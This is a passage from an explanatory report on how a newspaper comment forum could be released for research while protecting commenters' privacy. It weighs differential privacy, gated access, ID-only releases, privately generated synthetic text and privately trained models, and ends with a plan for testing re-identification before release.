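ε is the limit on what anyone can learn about one user, and δ is roughly the probability that the limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the noise in a topic's average is about 159/n, where n is the number of users in the topic. About 89,000 users have written more than ten comments. If each contributed one comment, 25 broad topics would have about 3,570 users each and a noise of 0.04. The 1,722 narrow topics would have 52 users each and a noise of 3.1, three times the length of an embedding. Private averages could therefore support a classifier for broad topics such as sport and politics, but not one for narrow topics such as individual football clubs.

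### Controlling who gets the data

A gated download keeps the details but gives them only to approved people. The *OP-R1 Reddit corpus*, for example, contains 46.9 million unaltered posts and comments from 37 Reddit forums about drugs. The maintainers review each request by hand and require a verifiable institution and a specific research purpose. Recipients agree not to identify, contact or monitor anyone, not to pass the data on, and not to upload them to commercial AI services that may keep them. They may not release a model that can reproduce identifying content. They must report any accidental disclosure within 72 hours and delete their copies on request.

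Restricting access to the file matters a great deal here, because the file itself does not protect users' identities. The maintainers hashed the usernames using HMAC with a random 256-bit secret, which is far too long to guess, but they left Reddit's own post numbers in place. Anyone with the file can look up a number on Reddit and read the username. The maintainers kept the numbers so that people labelling the posts could see them in context, and they tell recipients to treat every record as identifiable. They recommend hashing the post numbers as well before any wider release. That would keep the threads intact, but a search engine could still find many of the posts by their text.

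Gated access protects best against acquaintances. The woman's colleague, for example, has no research project and would have to lie to get the file. It protects less well against leaks or an approved researcher who recognises someone, because an agreement makes misuse punishable but can't prevent it.

A secure environment goes further by keeping the data on the host's computers. A researcher logs in or sends her code, the code runs there, and staff check the results before she can take them away. This prevents bulk copying and lets the host remove a deleted comment for everybody at once. Researchers could also work with the original text, which the current release doesn't include, so they could try a newer encoder and read the comments a classifier gets wrong. DerStandard's dataset is already at a supercomputing centre, so suitable machines shouldn't be hard to find.

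This protection takes staff time, causes delays and gives researchers less freedom to use their own tools. Other scientists also have to apply for access to repeat an analysis. Even checked results can reveal information about individuals. If a researcher exports the average number of votes for 50 users and later the average for 49 of them, the fiftieth user's number can be calculated from the two averages. Staff who check each table separately would miss this.

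### Publishing only comment numbers

The team could instead publish a list of comment numbers, perhaps with labels, and let researchers fetch the text from the newspaper's website. If the woman has deleted her comment, they can't fetch it. This works very well for deletions, at least when researchers don't keep old copies, but it doesn't hide who wrote the remaining comments, because each number leads directly to the text and the alias.

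Leaving out the text also protects people less than it seems to. A companion file to the *OP-R1 Reddit corpus* contains only post numbers, times, reply links and statistics for 1.1 million users. One row can cover up to 500 of a user's threads, so a single post that is still online links the entire row to a username. The maintainers designed the file for use with their own archived copy of the text, so it doesn't reflect later deletions either.

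Twitter's 2020 contest shows how hard it is to respect deletions in a file that people can download. Belli and colleagues removed deleted tweets even from the test set used to score contestants, and planned to publish a list of the deletions so that contestants could update their copies. They put users' choices first, though they knew that a changing dataset makes results harder to reproduce. But a dishonest contestant could use such a list to identify the tweets that people wanted removed.

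For DerStandard, every research group would have to collect up to 75.6 million comments again, and groups collecting in different years would get different data. Most of the 382,167 comments under articles without metadata would be missing. The newspaper could also block the collection at any time. Fraxanet's team point out that many commercial platforms have already limited or closed the interfaces researchers relied on.

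### Synthetic comments

Synthetic comments, which a language model writes to resemble real ones, are attractive for AI training because they contain words, unlike embeddings. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data are inherently private, since a model may copy passages it has memorised.

Some teams rely on careful rewriting. In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite Reddit posts by active members of the site's LGBT forum, replacing personal details with others of the same kind. They tested whether a Google search for a synthetic post would find the original, and used a linkability threshold to remove 50 of 2,938 posts. This check is sensible, but a Google search is a weak attack compared with what an AI agent can do. The researchers also told the models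 to preserve each post's tone and spelling mistakes, which current models can use to recognise a writer.

Differential privacy can limit how much any one person's data affect the result. One way to apply it is private fine-tuning:

1. Take a general language model and a random batch of real comments.
2. For each comment, compute the gradient, a list of small changes to the model that would make the comment more probable.
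3. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed length C.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and change the model accordingly.
5. Repeat with new batches, then let the finished model write as many comments as needed.

For a batch of B comments with gradients gᵢ, each change to the model is proportional to

(1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

If C is 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 10 down to length 1. A comment about an unusual illness might otherwise change the model ten times as much as a typical comment, and clipping removes that extra influence. The noise then masks the influence that remains. Generating the synthetic text causes no further privacy loss because this step doesn't use the real comments again. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) explains that the synthetic text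 therefore has the same privacy guarantee as the model.

To protect a whole user, the team would have to combine all of that user's comments into one gradient before shortening it, or train on only a few of the comments. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), in *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a collection of texts, unlike a table, has no obvious entry for each individual. On a forum, the account can serve as that entry, so the team has good reason to keep stable hashes internally to group comments by account, even if it never publishes them.

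Private Evolution doesn't train a model, and therefore also works with commercial models that only answer queries. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A language model writes invented comments without seeing any real ones.
2. Each real comment votes for the invented comment with the nearest embedding.
3. The program adds noise to the vote counts.
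4. It keeps the comments with the most votes, and the language model writes variations of them.
5. The voting starts again with the new comments.

Suppose 400 real comments vote for an invented complaint about hospital waiting lists and three vote for one about trams. Noise of about 20 votes won't change the winner, but it hides whether the woman in Linz was among the 400. Every round reveals a little more, so the limits on what each round can reveal add up. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) studies a version that limits the total weight of each user's votes, however much she has written.

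A third method uses vec2text, the inversion attack, to write the synthetic text. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) take one text from each user, compress its embedding to 20 numbers and use a grid to group similar texts. They include each text with a certain probability and drop groups with too few included texts, with a minimum of 30 to 60 depending on the setting. They then average the full embeddings in each remaining group, add noise and use vec2text to turn the average into words. Users' own devices can compute the embeddings, and two separate servers can compute the sums. A chatbot company could therefore, in principle, learn what people ask without collecting their conversations.

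Even with differential privacy, a synthetic text may be very close to a rare real one. Dropping the small groups addresses this problem. With ε = 4, at most about one in 100,000 rare texts had a close synthetic neighbour. The rate was higher for Aug-PE, a version of Private Evolution for text, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Dropping the small groups also means that a researcher interested in people with an unusual illness would find hardly anything about them.

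### How good is private synthetic text?

Bao and colleagues trained a program on synthetic Yelp reviews to predict the one-to-five star ratings of real reviews. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) used 8,948 Reddit posts about poverty and financial hardship, and measured how well a small model trained on the synthetic posts predicted the next word of real ones. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) includes a test of private rewriting on Reddit posts about mental health.

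| Method | ε | What it protects | Result | Result without privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning of two small models (Ma and Rajtmajer) | 1 to 4 | One post | About 5% of next words right | 17.9% and 24.4% |
| Aug-PE (Bao and colleagues) | 4 | One review | 49% of ratings right | 52% |
| Averages and vec2text (Bao and colleagues) | 4 | One review per user | 30% to 32% | 47% to 51% |
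| The same | 8 | One review per user | 42% to 45% | 47% to 51% |
| Rewriting each post (*Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*) | 250 | One post | Coherence of 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.39 for the original posts |

For comparison, a program trained on the real Yelp reviews got 63% of the ratings right, and guessing would get 20%. Most of Aug-PE's loss therefore comes from synthetic text being a poor substitute for real reviews, and only three points come from the noise. Bao and colleagues call their own method competitive with Aug-PE from ε = 8, which overstates its performance given a gap of at least six points. But classifying reviews directly by the noisy averages was just as accurate as generating text from them first, at 46%, so a team that only wants a classifier can skip the synthetic comments.

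Ponomareva and colleagues consider private fine-tuning the best way to produce synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power, so the 5% result, from only a few thousand posts, doesn't rule it out. DerStandard has far more comments, but if the guarantee covers whole users, the relevant count is its 248,000 users. Each of Bao and colleagues' datasets, by comparison, had about a million records.

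Differential privacy can also degrade language quality. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five models on three collections at four levels of privacy. Under stronger privacy, the models' texts were at least 77% shorter, 9% less grammatical and 10% less varied. Such text would be of little use for teaching a chatbot natural Austrian German.

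The value of ε matters as much as the quality of the text. The experiment with ε = 250 made the posts much less coherent but gave no meaningful guarantee, because that limit allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸. Ma and Rajtmajer's own method stayed accurate with ε between 1 and 4, but its noise applies only to the choice among several rewritten versions of each private post. All the versions come from that post, so ε doesn't limit what the finished text reveals.

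Newer methods may narrow the gap. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) uses privately protected embeddings to steer a model that fills in many words at once. On two datasets, this method produced more useful text than Private Evolution or private fine-tuning, and it was much faster than Private Evolution.

Synthetic comments made with a strong privacy guarantee for each user protect all four things at stake. They contain no real accounts to trace, and the woman's words, illness and politics barely influence them. Deletion matters less, because the synthetic text would have been almost the same if she had deleted her comments before the team made it. But synthetic comments can't show who answered whom on the real forum, so they suit AI training much better than the study of online arguments.

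### Training a language model privately

A developer who has the real comments can skip the synthetic text and train a language model from scratch with shortened, noisy gradients. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, this way on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. With that guarantee, someone who was 50% sure that a passage was in the training data could become at most 88% sure.

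| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, not private | GPT-2, slightly larger, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. To test for memorisation, they gave their privately trained model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its continuations with the next 50. They found no exact or close copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but they didn't test whether the model had learned someone's opinions or style.

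The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the team counted each copy separately. On a forum, the protection for a person could be much weaker than for a single sequence. If a user has written 280 comments of 32 tokens each and the developer keeps them together, they fill about nine sequences, and adding the limits for those sequences gives up to 18 for the user. If the developer shuffles all the forum's comments first, the user's could end up in 280 different sequences, which raises the limit to as much as 560. The probability that the limit fails would also grow.

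Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the VaultGemma paper warns that it can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't protect the data from the model's original training. If that data already included the DerStandard forum through an ordinary web crawl, private fine-tuning on the same comments can't remove what the model learned from them. Synthetic comments, including those from Private Evolution, have the same problem if the model that generates them was trained on the originals.

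### A test before release

Whichever option a team chooses, it should attack its own data before anyone else can. A reasonable test for a forum would have five steps:

1. **Name the attackers.** For DerStandard, these would include a colleague who knows one comment, a stranger with the live website, a company with AI agents, and anyone who kept an earlier version of the dataset.
2. **Decide what would stop publication.** The team might cancel the release if the colleague's attack finds more than 1% of people at 90% precision, or if anyone reconstructs a deleted comment word for word. It should write this down before it sees any results.
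3. **Try to link records to people.** Independent researchers would search for volunteers who had revealed their aliases, including people who only vote and people who have closed their accounts. They should also search for people who aren't in the file, to count false matches. Matching against comments that are already public, such as those in One Million Posts, would add a larger sample.
4. **Try to recover text.** The researchers would train an inversion attack on German comments with the same encoder, then run it on comments it had never seen. They would also try candidate matching with both exact and half-remembered texts.
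5. **Report recall at the chosen precision.** They should do this for each attacker, and separately for the most active users, since an average can hide the people at greatest risk.

The number of volunteers limits what the test can establish. If the researchers look for n people and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 300 volunteers that is 1%, or almost 2,500 of DerStandard's users. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 volunteers. Volunteers may also be easier or harder to find than people who refuse to take part.

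Synthetic text needs a different test because it has no rows to match. Auditors usually plant invented texts, called canaries, among the real ones and check whether they leave traces in the output. Strange canaries work well for testing a trained model directly, but according to *The Canary's Echo* (2025), they influence the synthetic text less and are harder to detect there. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses canaries written by a language model instead. To look for their traces, it trains a second model on the exact synthetic dataset intended for release.

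Aketi and colleagues' audit of Private Evolution shows how much the measured leak depends on the attack. The theoretical limit on the leak was ε = 1.695. The researchers tested eight attacks for detecting whether a particular user had taken part, most of which planted 64 texts among the 8,192 that users voted on. The simplest attack, which planted nothing, revealed a leak of only about 0.25. Carefully chosen paraphrases of a real user's texts raised this to as much as 0.68, and an artificial user whose texts were random strings raised it to 1.11. A team that ran only the simplest attack would have underestimated the leak, as measured by ε, by a factor of more than four.

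Passing the test therefore shows only that these attackers, using these methods, failed to re-identify these people. It can't rule out a better attack later, or a new dataset that makes it possible to link the comments to a person. Ma and Rajtmajer add that testing synthetic texts one at a time can miss an attacker who combines many of them to rebuild a person's profile. Repeating the test every year would catch some of these problems, but only a team that still controls access to the data can do much about a bad result.
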